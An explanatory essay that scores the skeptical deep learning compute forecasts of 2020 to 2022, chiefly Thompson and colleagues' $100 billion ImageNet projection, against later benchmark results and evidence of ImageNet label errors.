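# How the skeptical deep learning forecasts of 2020 to 2022 held up

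## What did the skeptics predict, and how can the predictions be scored?

Deep learning is the method behind most of the artificial intelligence of the past fifteen years. Programmers build a large network of simple arithmetic units rather than writing rules for the task, and a computer adjusts the network, example by example, until its answers are good enough. Better answers have usually taken more computing power. Between 2020 and 2022, several researchers and critics argued that the cost of this computing was becoming unsustainable, and that progress would soon have to slow down or come from somewhere else.

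Those forecasts are now old enough to check, but checking them is not simple. Most of the forecasters claimed something narrower than the headlines about them suggested, and some attached conditions that make it hard to say what would count as a miss.

### What training costs

A neural network is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for good values for these parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that should shrink the error. It then repeats the process with the next example. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

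The totals are so large that they are measured in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that an ordinary laptop would need about a year to do that much. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train.

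More compute improves performance, but with diminishing returns. In an example from a later CSET report, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of AI-written computer programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. Failures therefore fell from 35% to 25%, a reduction of two-sevenths. If the relation is a power law, multiplying the budget by a given factor always cuts failures by the same proportion. Another tenfold increase, to $1 billion, would then leave about 18% of programs failing, and halving the original 35% would take about 115 times the original budget.

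Improvements in price-performance and algorithmic efficiency counteract the rising bill. Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. At the cloud prices that Lohn and Musser used, a petaFLOPS-day on Google's chips cost about $450, and better chips can lower that. Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Lohn and Musser note that by 2018, researchers could match a well-known 2012 image-recognition network with one twenty-fifth of the computation. The cost of a result is the FLOP it needs divided by the FLOP a dollar buys. Both numbers change over time, so any cost projection depends on assumptions about each, even if they are unstated.

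### The growth OpenAI measured

Much of the worry goes back to OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (16 May 2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This 3.4-month doubling is the compute trendline. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold in all, whereas Moore's law, under which the power of a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. Older commentary uses slightly different numbers because the post first gave 3.5 months and an 18-month Moore's law, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records.

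OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute used to train AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom, in two ways. The first counts operations. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images, 90 times each. A forward pass on one image took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, each counted as two operations, and adjusting the parameters brought the work to three times that of the forward pass alone. The total is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaFLOPS-days. As a check, the researchers also calculated the compute from the hardware, two graphics chips running for five to six days at an assumed third of their rated speed, and got 0.0058 petaFLOPS-days. They hoped to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for measuring 300,000-fold growth.

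The choice of models matters more than the arithmetic. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had disclosed enough to estimate it. The trendline therefore tracks record-setting individual training runs, not a company's total stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI's stock grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, but this doesn't show whether the trendline held, because a company can use the extra chips to serve customers or run many small experiments.

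Custom chips explained part of the growth, but OpenAI found that most of it came from researchers learning to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The skeptics were right to focus on this, because doubling computation by buying twice as many chips doubles the bill, which doesn't happen when the doubling comes from cheaper computation.

OpenAI's researchers expected cost to stop the trend eventually, but they thought the absolute limits were far away. They wrote that the hardware for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. The limits seem to have been closer than they thought. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes a little over five tenfold increases, and the compute used in the largest runs was growing roughly tenfold a year. If prices had stayed the same, a single training run would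 have needed the entire world's hardware budget by about 2023.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) took up the question within two months. A forum post of March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, summarises its argument. Compute per dollar was growing four to twelve times more slowly than the compute in the biggest projects, so even firms the size of Google and Amazon could keep up the pace for about two and a half years at most. Ben Garfinkel, who like Carey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, drew a more pessimistic conclusion about AI itself. He argued that if recent progress had taken such a large increase in compute, then compute was producing less progress than people had supposed. The 2019 post's writer had at first read the same chart as evidence that powerful AI was closer than it seemed. OpenAI had measured only compute, which is an input to AI progress, so its chart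 alone could not show which reading was right.

### The forecasts

Five publications carry most of the skeptical case.

- July 2020: Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, drew on 1,058 research papers to estimate how much extra compute each improvement had taken in five areas, among them image recognition and translation. They concluded that progress along the same lines was fast becoming unsustainable, economically, technically and environmentally.
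- October 2021: the same four authors took the argument to a wider readership in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, put the price of training an image classifier with a 5% error rate at $100 billion.
- January 2022: Lohn and Musser extended the compute trendline forward and set the resulting bills against those of the largest scientific projects. They expected the trendline to break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not broken already.
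- March 2022: Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who had long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbolic rules, published an essay in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He argued that bigger models were becoming more fluent without becoming more trustworthy, and that returns to scale might already be diminishing.
- October 2022: Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of text in existence and found that developers would probably exhaust the high-quality part before 2026.

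Marcus's piece is an essay with no quantitative model behind it. The other four rest on calculations that a reader can redo.

### Inputs, targets and progress

People who discuss these forecasts tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a trend in some input will break, for example that the compute used in the largest training runs will stop doubling every 3.4 months. The second is that reaching a particular target, such as a 5% error rate on a particular test, will cost more than anyone will pay. The third, which is the one most readers care about, is that progress in AI will slow.

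None of the three implies another. Compute growth can fall below its trendline while progress continues, if algorithms improve fast enough or the slower growth is still fast. A target can be prohibitively expensive to reach with 2020 methods but cheap with 2024 methods. Progress can also slow while every input keeps growing, if returns are diminishing.

| Forecast | Will an input trend break? | Will a target cost too much? | Will progress slow? |
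|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | Implied: nobody will pay for the projected growth | Yes, by current methods | Yes, unless methods become far more efficient |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Yes, within two to three years | Not the question | It will continue, but from other sources |
| Marcus in Nautilus, 2022 | Not the question | Not the question | Perhaps already, on reasoning and truthfulness |
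| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, for text, if trends continue | Not the question | It might |

Lohn and Musser separated their claim about compute from their claim about AI progress more clearly than most. They were nearly certain that the compute trendline would break, but wrote in the same report that "AI progress will not grind to a halt". Their prediction of slower progress also required that nothing make up for the missing compute, and they argued for this separately. Algorithms had been improving quickly, but in their judgement not quickly enough to compensate. They may have been right about the trendline and wrong about whether anything would compensate, or the reverse, and a single verdict on the report would hide that.

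Press coverage was less careful. According to the one-line summary attached to WIRED's *Prepare for Artificial Intelligence to Produce Less Wizardry*, which reported on the 2020 paper, progress on tasks like translation and self-driving "is likely to slow". Translation was one of the five areas Thompson and colleagues had studied, but self-driving was not. They had also given an alternative to slower progress, which the summary leaves out.

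Part of Marcus's essay is hard to score for a different reason, because it is about what deep learning can ever achieve by scale alone and gives no rate or date. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as being about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human ability. That describes much of it fairly, but in 2022 he also wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", which is a claim about the models of the day. That claim should be scored separately, using the 2022 wording rather than his later description.

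### Four verdicts

A forecast counts as right if what it predicted happened roughly when the forecaster expected and for the reason given. It counts as wrong if what it predicted had not happened by the expected time, or if a quantity it depended on turned out to be far from the estimate.

Some forecasts come true for a reason other than the one given. Lohn and Musser gave three causes for the break they predicted from the trendline: the expense of training, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of moving data among thousands of processors. Suppose the largest runs fell below the trendline when predicted, but companies could easily have afforded to stay on it. The date would be right but the explanation wrong, and it would be a mistake to trust the same explanation in the next forecast.

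The fourth verdict is "untested", for conditional forecasts whose condition failed. Such a forecast has neither succeeded nor failed. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that good text would be exhausted "if current trends continue", and they listed ways the trends might not, including synthetic data and training methods that need less text. In their conclusion they also state, without the condition, that high-quality language data "will be exhausted by 2026". It is fairer to score the conditional version.

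If a bet is voided when its conditions aren't met, a forecaster can add enough conditions to avoid ever losing. Optimists do this too. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2018 that it would be "a mistake to be confident" that the trend would not continue in the short term. No later event could refute that, because even if the trend had stopped the next day, confidence that it would stop could still have been unjustified. They also said that, given enough economic incentive, the trend could run for "several more years". That claim can at least be compared with the record, though "could" makes it hard to refute.

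The predictions by Thompson and colleagues are the hard ones to score. Their projected costs run to sums larger than the world economy, and they never expected anyone to pay them. In the 2020 paper, they explain that this is partly because the costs would be prohibitive and partly because so much effort was going into efficiency. In the magazine article, they write that extrapolating so far would be unreasonable if they thought researchers would follow the trajectory to its end, and add, "We don't." They aren't wrong just because nobody has spent $100 billion on an image classifier. They would say the calculation was meant to show that nobody would.

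They offered a choice rather than a prediction. In 2020 they said that deep learning must "either find a way to increase performance without increasing computing power" or stagnate, a statement also quoted in *The computational limits of deep learning*, a summary from their laboratory, MIT CSAIL. In 2021 they wrote that the field must adapt how it does deep learning "or face a future of much slower progress".

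The 2020 sentence can be proved false because it leaves out the possibility that developers might keep increasing computing power, find the money for it, and get better performance in return. If that happened on a large scale, the sentence taken literally is false, however much efficiency improved in the meantime. The 2021 sentence is much harder to prove false. Nearly any change of technique could pass for adaptation, and the authors also counted more powerful hardware as a way out. Read that loosely, the sentence would still hold if the field multiplied its spending a thousandfold and changed its methods only a little.

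Thompson and colleagues also estimated how large the adaptation would have to be. On their more optimistic curve, cutting the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to 5% would take about 100,000 times more computing than the best system of 2020 had used. To get there economically, they wrote, hardware, algorithms and other improvements would together have to supply a gain that large. This estimate can be tested even though nobody followed the projected path. If researchers reached 5% after a far smaller gain, the curve was wrong. If they needed something close to the full 100,000, Thompson and colleagues were right about how much had to change, and the remaining question is whether such a change was ever as unlikely as the word "prohibitive" suggested.

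## How did Thompson and colleagues arrive at a $100 billion training run?

The 100,000-fold gain and the $100 billion cost come from the same calculation. Thompson and colleagues plotted the error rates of published systems against the computing those systems had used and drew a line through the points. They extended the line to an error rate of 5% and priced the implied compute at cloud rates. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect compute requirements to rise steeply. The dollar figure doesn't depend on this theory, but the theory supports their argument by suggesting that the steep rise is inherent to deep learning and that minor improvements won't remove it.

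### Why compute should grow at least as the fourth power

The theory starts from a general fact about estimation, that error shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Error here means root mean squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions typically fall from the truth. If performance is defined as one divided by error, making it k times better takes at least k² times as many examples. For the same reason, pollsters have to interview four times as many people to halve their margin of error.

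Deep learning needs still more computation because its networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Noisy Student, the best ImageNet system when Thompson and colleagues first wrote, had 480 million parameters and 1.2 million labelled training images, or 400 parameters per labelled image. If a network has to stay overparameterised as the data grows, k² times as many examples require k² times as many parameters. Training computation grows with the number of examples times the number of parameters, since every example has to pass through the whole network. It therefore grows at least as k² × k², or k⁴. Thompson and colleagues told magazine readers that a tenfold improvement needs at least 10,000 times the computation.

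Thompson and colleagues argued that people accept deep learning's computing demands because it is flexible, which they illustrated with a simulation. They generated data in which only 10 of 1,000 possible variables mattered. A model given the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that included all 1,000 needed 1,500. Adding a penalty that pushes useless parameters towards zero reduced this to 175. The penalty saved much less computation than data, because the computer still had to work through all 1,000 variables. A fourth model represented a human expert who had picked nine variables correctly and one wrongly. It improved quickly and then stopped, because more data could not supply the missing variable. In this analogy, deep learning is the penalised 1,000-variable model, which needs far more computation than the expert's model but can keep improving.

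The fourth power is a lower bound. In the 2022 revision of the paper, Thompson and colleagues extended the argument for it to any smooth measure of error that averages over examples, which includes the quantities that networks minimise during training. The argument applies less clearly to ImageNet's error rate, which is the share of images for which the system's top guess is wrong, because a count of right and wrong answers isn't smooth. The theory gives a reason to expect the computation required to grow steeply, but Thompson and colleagues had to estimate the actual rate from data.

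### A line through 51 models

Few of the 1,058 papers reported their computing use. Thompson and colleagues had 51 usable models for ImageNet. Where a paper gave the size of a network but not its operation count, they estimated the count from the size.

They then fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀(error) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log₁₀(compute)

Compute here is relative to AlexNet. The slope of −0.11 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the error rate by 10^−0.11, or about 0.78, a cut of 22%. The compute needed therefore grows as the inverse of the error rate raised to the power of 1/0.11, or about nine. Halving the error rate then takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute.

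This estimate was very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much compute. Compute explained 43% of the variance in the logarithm of error, and other factors accounted for the rest.

The ninth power agrees with the best-known comparison in the field. NASNet-A, a 2018 model, had half of AlexNet's error rate and used more than 1,000 times as much computing, which implies about the tenth power. According to Thompson and colleagues, better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which directly raised the cost. They also saw hope in the gap between the ninth power observed in practice and the fourth power that theory requires, because it might mean that large algorithmic improvements were still undiscovered.

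In the supplement to the 2020 paper, Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the regression to test whether better algorithms were already helping. They found that at a fixed level of compute, the error rate fell by about 9% a year. Including the year also raised the share of variance explained from 43% to 55%. The slope on compute stayed at −0.11, so they concluded that allowing for algorithmic progress does not reduce the dependence on computing.

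That is a fair reading of the slope, but the same regression also implies that error could reach 5% without any increase in compute. If it keeps falling at that yearly rate, it gets from 11.5% to 5% in about nine years. The cost projections have no term for time, so they leave this route out. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues already had an estimate of how fast algorithms were improving, but they projected as if it were zero.

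### The fourteenth power

Thompson and colleagues could not calculate a price from the ninth-power regression because it measured compute as the number of operations in a single pass through the network. A training run consists of a great many passes, and the number varies between models. To estimate the cost of a training run, they needed the other measure, hardware burden, which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time.

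When Thompson and colleagues repeated the ImageNet regression with hardware burden, the slope was −0.07. The compute needed for training therefore appeared to grow as about the fourteenth power of performance (1/0.07 ≈ 14), and the $100 billion estimate is based on this exponent.

The best system of 2020 had an error rate of 11.5%, and the target was 5%, so performance had to improve by a factor of 2.3. Raising 2.3 to the fourteenth power gives about 116,000, which Thompson and colleagues rounded to 100,000. On their curve, an error rate of 11.5% corresponded to a training run of about 10²³ FLOP costing about $1 million. Multiplying both by 100,000 gives 10²⁸ FLOP and $100 billion. Using the ninth power instead gives a factor of about 1,800 and a cost of about $2 billion.

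Thompson and colleagues took their prices from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), a study of what it cost to train language models. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* put the rent for one Nvidia V100, a leading processor of the time, at between $0.74 and $2.48 an hour. A V100 is rated at roughly 15 trillion operations a second, or 5.4 × 10¹⁶ an hour. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore take about 185 billion V100-hours, and cost about $140 billion at the lower rent or $460 billion at the higher. The projected $100 billion matches the lower figure, rounded to the nearest power of ten. It also assumes that processors run at their full rated speed and that no better or cheaper ones become available.

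The price per FLOP was reasonable at the time. At Lohn and Musser's figure of $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the same run would cost about $50 billion. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the number of FLOP, and therefore from the exponent.

Readers of the magazine article had no way to see this. Thompson and colleagues write that computing requirements have grown with "at least the ninth power" of performance and that halving the error takes more than 500 times the resources. Three paragraphs later they say that a 5% error rate would take 10¹⁹ billion operations and cost $100 billion, without mentioning the fourteenth power or the second regression. "At least" makes the passage technically consistent, but anyone who uses the ninth power to calculate the requirements for a 5% error rate will get a result about 50 times too low. A research brief that Thompson and colleagues wrote for MIT in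 September 2020 has the same gap between the ninth power and the 100,000-fold increase, though it refers readers to the full paper for the hardware-burden analysis.

Thompson and colleagues were right to estimate the cost from hardware burden, since the cost covers the whole training run, but they had little hardware data. Their inventory lists 43 ImageNet models with a known hardware burden, but the regression table reports only 13 observations. The slope and test statistic in that table imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 50 for the exponent. At the low end, reaching a 5% error rate takes about 1,000 times more compute and costs around $1 billion. At the high end, it takes about 10¹⁸ times more compute, so the data barely constrain the $100 billion estimate.

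The magazine article also gives a date, which comes from a separate extrapolation: plotting the best error rate against the year and continuing the line gives 5% in 2025. Thompson and colleagues combined this with the compute curve to estimate that, if progress kept its pace, a system with a 5% error rate would arrive then and cost $100 billion.

### Projections for five tasks

Thompson and colleagues made the same calculation for four other benchmarks. MS COCO tests whether a system can find the objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. SQuAD 1.1 consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. CoNLL 2003 tests whether a system can find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, and WMT 2014 tests translation, here from English into French. In each case "error" means the distance from a perfect score. A translation error of 54.4% means that the system scored 45.6 out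 of 100 on a measure of overlap with human translations, on which human translators also score below 100. It doesn't mean that over half the sentences are wrong.

On question answering the exponent was 7.7, lower than on ImageNet. On the other three tasks it was about 50.

Thompson and colleagues made two projections for each target. The polynomial projection is the power law described above, in which *multiplying* performance by a fixed factor multiplies compute by a fixed factor. In the exponential projection, *adding* a fixed amount to performance multiplies compute by a fixed factor. On ImageNet, an error rate of 11.5% is a performance of 1/0.115, or 8.7, and an error rate of 5% is a performance of 20. Each additional unit of performance takes about 14 times more compute (the match with the exponent of 14 is a coincidence). Going from 8.7 to 20 adds 11.3 units, so compute increases by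 a factor of 14 to the power of 11.3, or about 10¹³.

The 2020 paper gives compute in gigaflops, or billions of operations. The table below converts it to FLOP.

| Benchmark (best error in 2020) | Target error | Compute, polynomial (FLOP) | Cost, polynomial | Cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (11.5%) | 5% | 10²⁸ | $10¹¹ | $10¹⁹ |
| | 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |
| MS COCO (46.7%) | 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | $10²¹ |
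| | 10% | 10⁵³ | $10³⁶ | $10⁹⁹ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (4.6%) | 2% | 10²⁴ | $10⁷ | $10¹⁵ |
| | 1% | 10²⁷ | $10¹⁰ | $10³² |
| CoNLL 2003 (6.5%) | 2% | 10⁵² | $10³⁵ | $10⁷⁴ |
| | 1% | 10⁷⁰ | $10⁵³ | $10¹⁷³ |
| WMT 2014 English–French (54.4%) | 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | $10²² |
| | 10% | 10⁵² | $10³⁵ | $10¹⁰⁰ |

For scale, the world's annual economic output is about $10¹⁴, and all but three of these sums exceed it.

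The difference between the last two columns matters more than the size of the numbers, because it shows that the existing data don't determine the forecast. The polynomial and exponential curves fit those data about equally well. On ImageNet they explain 45% and 48% of the variance, and on the other tasks neither has a clear advantage except on SQuAD, where the exponential does somewhat better. Yet the polynomial puts the cost of the first target, a 5% error rate, at $100 billion, and the exponential puts it at 100 million times that. Thompson and colleagues reported both estimates and called the polynomial the more optimistic. In the magazine they quoted only the lower, polynomial figure.

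### The 2022 revision

In July 2022 Thompson and colleagues posted a new version of the paper, based on 1,527 papers. They kept the title and the argument but changed nearly every number in the projections.

| Benchmark (best error in 2022) | Target error | Compute, polynomial (FLOP) | Cost, polynomial | Cost, exponential | Polynomial cost against 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (9.0%) | 5% | 10²⁶ | $10⁹ | $10¹⁴ | 100 times lower |
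| | 1% | 10³³ | $10¹⁶ | $10⁷⁵ | 10⁴ times lower |
| MS COCO (38.7%) | 30% | 10²³ | $10⁶ | $10⁸ | 10⁹ times lower |
| | 10% | 10³¹ | $10¹⁴ | $10³² | 10²² times lower |
| SQuAD 1.1 (9.4%) | 2% | 10²⁹ | $10¹² | $10³⁴ | 10⁵ times higher |
| | 1% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | $10⁷¹ | 10⁵ times higher |
| CoNLL 2003 (5.4%) | 2% | 10³⁹ | $10²² | $10⁴⁴ | 10¹³ times lower |
| | 1% | 10⁵⁰ | $10³³ | $10¹⁰³ | 10²⁰ times lower |

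Thompson and colleagues switched from gigaflops to FLOP in 2022, which makes the compute figures in the two versions easy to misread side by side. The printed figure for ImageNet at 5% rises from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁶, but the compute requirement actually fell by a factor of a hundred. For COCO at 30%, both versions print 10²³, although the requirement fell by a factor of a billion. The dollar columns can be compared directly because a dollar buys about 10¹⁷ FLOP in both versions.

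Translation is missing from the second table. Thompson and colleagues found that systems with more compute translated better, but concluded that compute varied too little between systems for them to estimate the slope reliably. Two years earlier, they used 13 translation systems to project a cost of $10¹⁵.

For ImageNet, the new hardware-burden exponent is 10.8, down from about 14, and the best error rate had fallen from 11.5% to 9.0%. Performance now had to improve by a factor of 1.8, which meant multiplying computation by 1.8 to the power of 10.8, or about 570. The authors give 567, compared with 100,000 in the 2020 paper. Comparing these two multipliers exaggerates the change because they start from different systems. In absolute terms, the requirement fell from 10²⁸ to 10²⁶ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that drop came from the flatter curve and half from a lower starting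 point, because the new curve puts an 11.5% error rate at about 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the old figure.

The revised curve uses 104 observations instead of 13, but most of the added ones are estimates. Only 36 ImageNet models came with enough detail to calculate hardware burden. Another 69 or so had only an operation count, which the authors converted into hardware burden using the relation between the two measures in the 11 models that had both. The new confidence interval, 9.5 to 12.3, looks narrow partly because the regression treats the converted values as measurements.

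Meanwhile the exponent for network operations rose from 9 to about 12. (The table in the revision has 12.1 and the text 12.5, apparently because the authors rounded the slope before inverting it.) Halving the error now took more than 5,000 times the compute, ten times the 2020 figure, while the projected cost of reaching a 5% error rate was a hundred times smaller. The exponent rose because of the extra models. The definition of network operations had also changed, from one pass to the whole of training, including any preliminary training on other data. That seems to have made little difference, since elsewhere in the revision the authors use the old single-pass measure and get 12.2.

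The other regressions on network operations gave similar results. The exponent was 11.9 for the most efficient tenth of models, and 15.5 with a time trend, which was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every three years. Compute now explained 71% of the variance, so the case that better ImageNet systems had used much more computing was stronger in 2022 than in 2020. However, there was less reason to think the next improvement would be unaffordable.

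For COCO, the 2020 regression used 33 systems and the new one used 20. Seven of the 20 had values converted using ImageNet's relation between the two measures, because no COCO model had both. The exponent dropped from about 50 to 16, which accounts for about six of the nine orders of magnitude in the fall from a quadrillion dollars to a million. The rest came from a better starting point. The estimated cost of matching the best system had fallen from about $1 million to about $100,000, and the starting error had improved to 38.7%, though the revision's list of the best systems includes one at 36.7%.

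The projected cost of "SQuAD at 2%" rose from $10 million in 2020 to $1 trillion in 2022, mostly because Thompson and colleagues changed how they scored answers. In 2020 they used a score that gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one, and the best system was 4.6% short of perfect. In 2022 they used exact match, which gives no partial credit, and the best system was 9.4% short. (People score about 91% on the first measure and 82% on the second.) Reaching a 2% error rate therefore meant reducing errors 2.3-fold under the old scoring and 4.7-fold under the new. The exponent also rose, from 7.7 to 10.5, but with the old 2.3-fold gap that would have raised the compute multiplier only about tenfold.

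For CoNLL, the revised exponent is 37.2, with a confidence interval from 20.4 to 200, so reaching a 2% error rate might take anywhere from a billion to 10⁸⁶ times more compute. Thompson and colleagues call this result preliminary, and they could have left it out of the projections on the same grounds they used to exclude translation.

The revision also adds a comparison with controlled experiments, in which researchers train one design at many sizes. Several people had complained that the first version lacked one, including the writer Gwern in the comments on a July 2020 forum post, *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Some of these experiments showed much better returns than the field as a whole. The exponent for the NASNet family, for example, was 5.3, compared with 12.2 for the field. Thompson and colleagues argue that such figures can mislead, because a design may improve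 steeply with size only because its small versions are bad. They calculate that if the NASNet trend continued, a NASNet with the compute of one of the largest vision models would have an error rate of 6.85%, over two points better than any system had achieved at the time. EfficientNet, a family that stayed close to the record at most sizes, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

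### How precise was the forecast?

The projections are so unstable because the exponent is one divided by the slope, and the slopes are close to zero. A COCO slope printed as 0.02 could have been between 0.015 and 0.025 before rounding, which corresponds to exponents between 67 and 40. With an exponent of 40, reaching 30% takes about 50 million times more compute. With an exponent of 67, it takes about 8 trillion times more. Rounding the slope to two decimal places therefore leaves the projected cost uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000. When the slope changed to 0.062 in 2022, the projection fell by about six orders of magnitude.

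In the magazine, Thompson and colleagues concede that the predictions "aren't precise" but say they don't need to be when the results are this extreme. That is a good defence when every plausible value leads to the same conclusion, as it does for a 1% error rate on ImageNet, which costs far more than the world's annual output on either version's curve. The defence is weaker for targets closer to existing performance. A $100 billion training run would have been out of reach for any company in 2021, while a $1 billion run would have been a very large investment that a few companies could consider. For COCO, the conclusion reverses, because the revised projection puts a 30% error rate at about $1 million, the same price that Thompson and colleagues assign to the best existing ImageNet system.

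The paper's wording barely changed to reflect this. In the revision, Thompson and colleagues still call the costs "prohibitive" and warn of stagnation, with no exception for COCO.

The 2020 and 2022 versions therefore need separate scores. In the magazine forecast, which is the one most people read, reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet with the methods of the day would take about 10²⁸ FLOP. The revision lowered that to about 10²⁶. A system that reached the same error rate with 10²⁵ FLOP would have beaten the first forecast by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of 10.

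## Were the benchmark targets ever reached?

As far as published scores show, nobody has reached any of the ten targets whose computing costs Thompson and colleagues estimated in 2020. This agrees with their forecast, since they didn't expect anyone to pay for the computing. But it doesn't confirm that cost was the reason, because targets can also be missed when the answer key contains mistakes, the scoring penalises good answers, or people stop trying.

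### The scores since 2020

The table below gives the targets as scores, so an ImageNet error rate of 5% appears as 95%. For the three text benchmarks, the later scores come from the systems that Thompson and colleagues listed as best in their 2022 revision. Both image records have improved since then. *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reported 92.4% on ImageNet, and *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training* (Zong, Song and Liu, 2023), which introduced the Co-DETR detector, reported 66.0 on COCO.

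| Benchmark (measure) | Scores needed for the two targets | Best in 2020 | Best later score | Gap to first target closed | 2020 price of first target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (% correct) | 95 and 99 | 88.5 | 92.4 (OmniVec, 2023) | 60% | $10¹¹ |
| MS COCO (average precision) | 70 and 90 | 53.3 | 66.0 (Co-DETR, 2023) | 76% | $10¹⁵ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1, with partial credit) | 98 and 99 | 95.4 | 95.7 (ANNA, 2022) | 13% | $10⁷ |
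| CoNLL 2003 (F1) | 98 and 99 | 93.5 | 94.6 (ACE, 2020) | 24% | $10³⁵ |
| WMT 2014 English–French (BLEU) | 70 and 90 | 45.6 | 46.4 (ADMIN, 2020) | 3% | $10¹⁵ |

Price was probably not the main obstacle, because researchers have made less progress toward the cheapest target than toward a far more expensive one. The cheapest was 2% on SQuAD, at $10 million, and they have closed about an eighth of that gap. On COCO, where the same method gave a price of a quadrillion dollars, they have closed three quarters of the gap.

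Few developers published the compute behind these scores. One exception is CoCa, the Google system that held the ImageNet record in the 2022 revision with 91.0% accuracy. Google reported training it for five days on 2,048 of its own chips, which comes to about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP at the chips' rated speed. The 2020 curve put an error rate of 11.5% at about 10²³ FLOP, and on that curve compute grows as the fourteenth power of performance. CoCa's 9.0% error rate should have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly ten times what it did take, so the curve was already too steep over the first short stretch of the extrapolation.

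The magazine article's date of 2025 for a 5% error rate looked more accurate at first. A steady decline from 11.5% in 2020 to 5% in 2025 would have put the record at about 7% in 2023, and OmniVec's error rate that year was 7.6%. But no system seems to have reached 5% by the end of 2025.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Researchers measure ImageNet accuracy on 50,000 validation images, each with one official label out of 1,000. The people who built the dataset searched the web for pictures of each class and then asked crowd workers to confirm that the label fitted, which is easier than choosing a label. A worker who sees a computer mouse on a desk will agree that "computer mouse" fits and has no reason to mention the keyboard beside it. A worker who doesn't know snakes may approve the wrong species.

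Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, instead had people choose labels for 10,000 of the images, ten from each class. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, the researchers first drew up a short list of plausible labels for each image. Annotators then picked every label that applied and matched one to each object.

A month later, in June 2020, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues published new labels for the validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. The new labels removed more than half of the labelling mistakes, and recent models had begun to agree with them more often than the official labels did. Models that accurate can be marked wrong for correct answers. Thompson and colleagues posted their first version the following month.

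Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of a test set's labels were wrong, and in ImageNet's validation set at least 6% were. Correcting the mistakes left the ranking of models unchanged, so ImageNet could still show which of two systems was better, but it was much less suitable for measuring how close a system was to perfect. The 6% figure came out in March 2021, seven months before the magazine article estimated the cost of reaching a 5% error rate.

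Some of the remaining errors are real mistakes by the models, not labelling problems. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every mistake that a few of the best models made on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per image. The models scored up to 97%. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes were correct answers, but about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

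In the most thorough check, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups, showed them suggestions from image-recognition software, and asked them to mark every object that stood out at first sight. They concluded that about 12% of the official labels are wrong. One "Saharan horned viper", for example, was a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also found that a third of the images fit more than one label and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

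If that 12% is right, the 5% target is strange, because a classifier that always gave a correct answer would disagree with the official label on at least 12% of images and score worse than the best system of 2020. To reach 5% error, a classifier would have to give the official wrong answer on about 59% of the mislabelled images, and to reach 1%, on about 92% of them.

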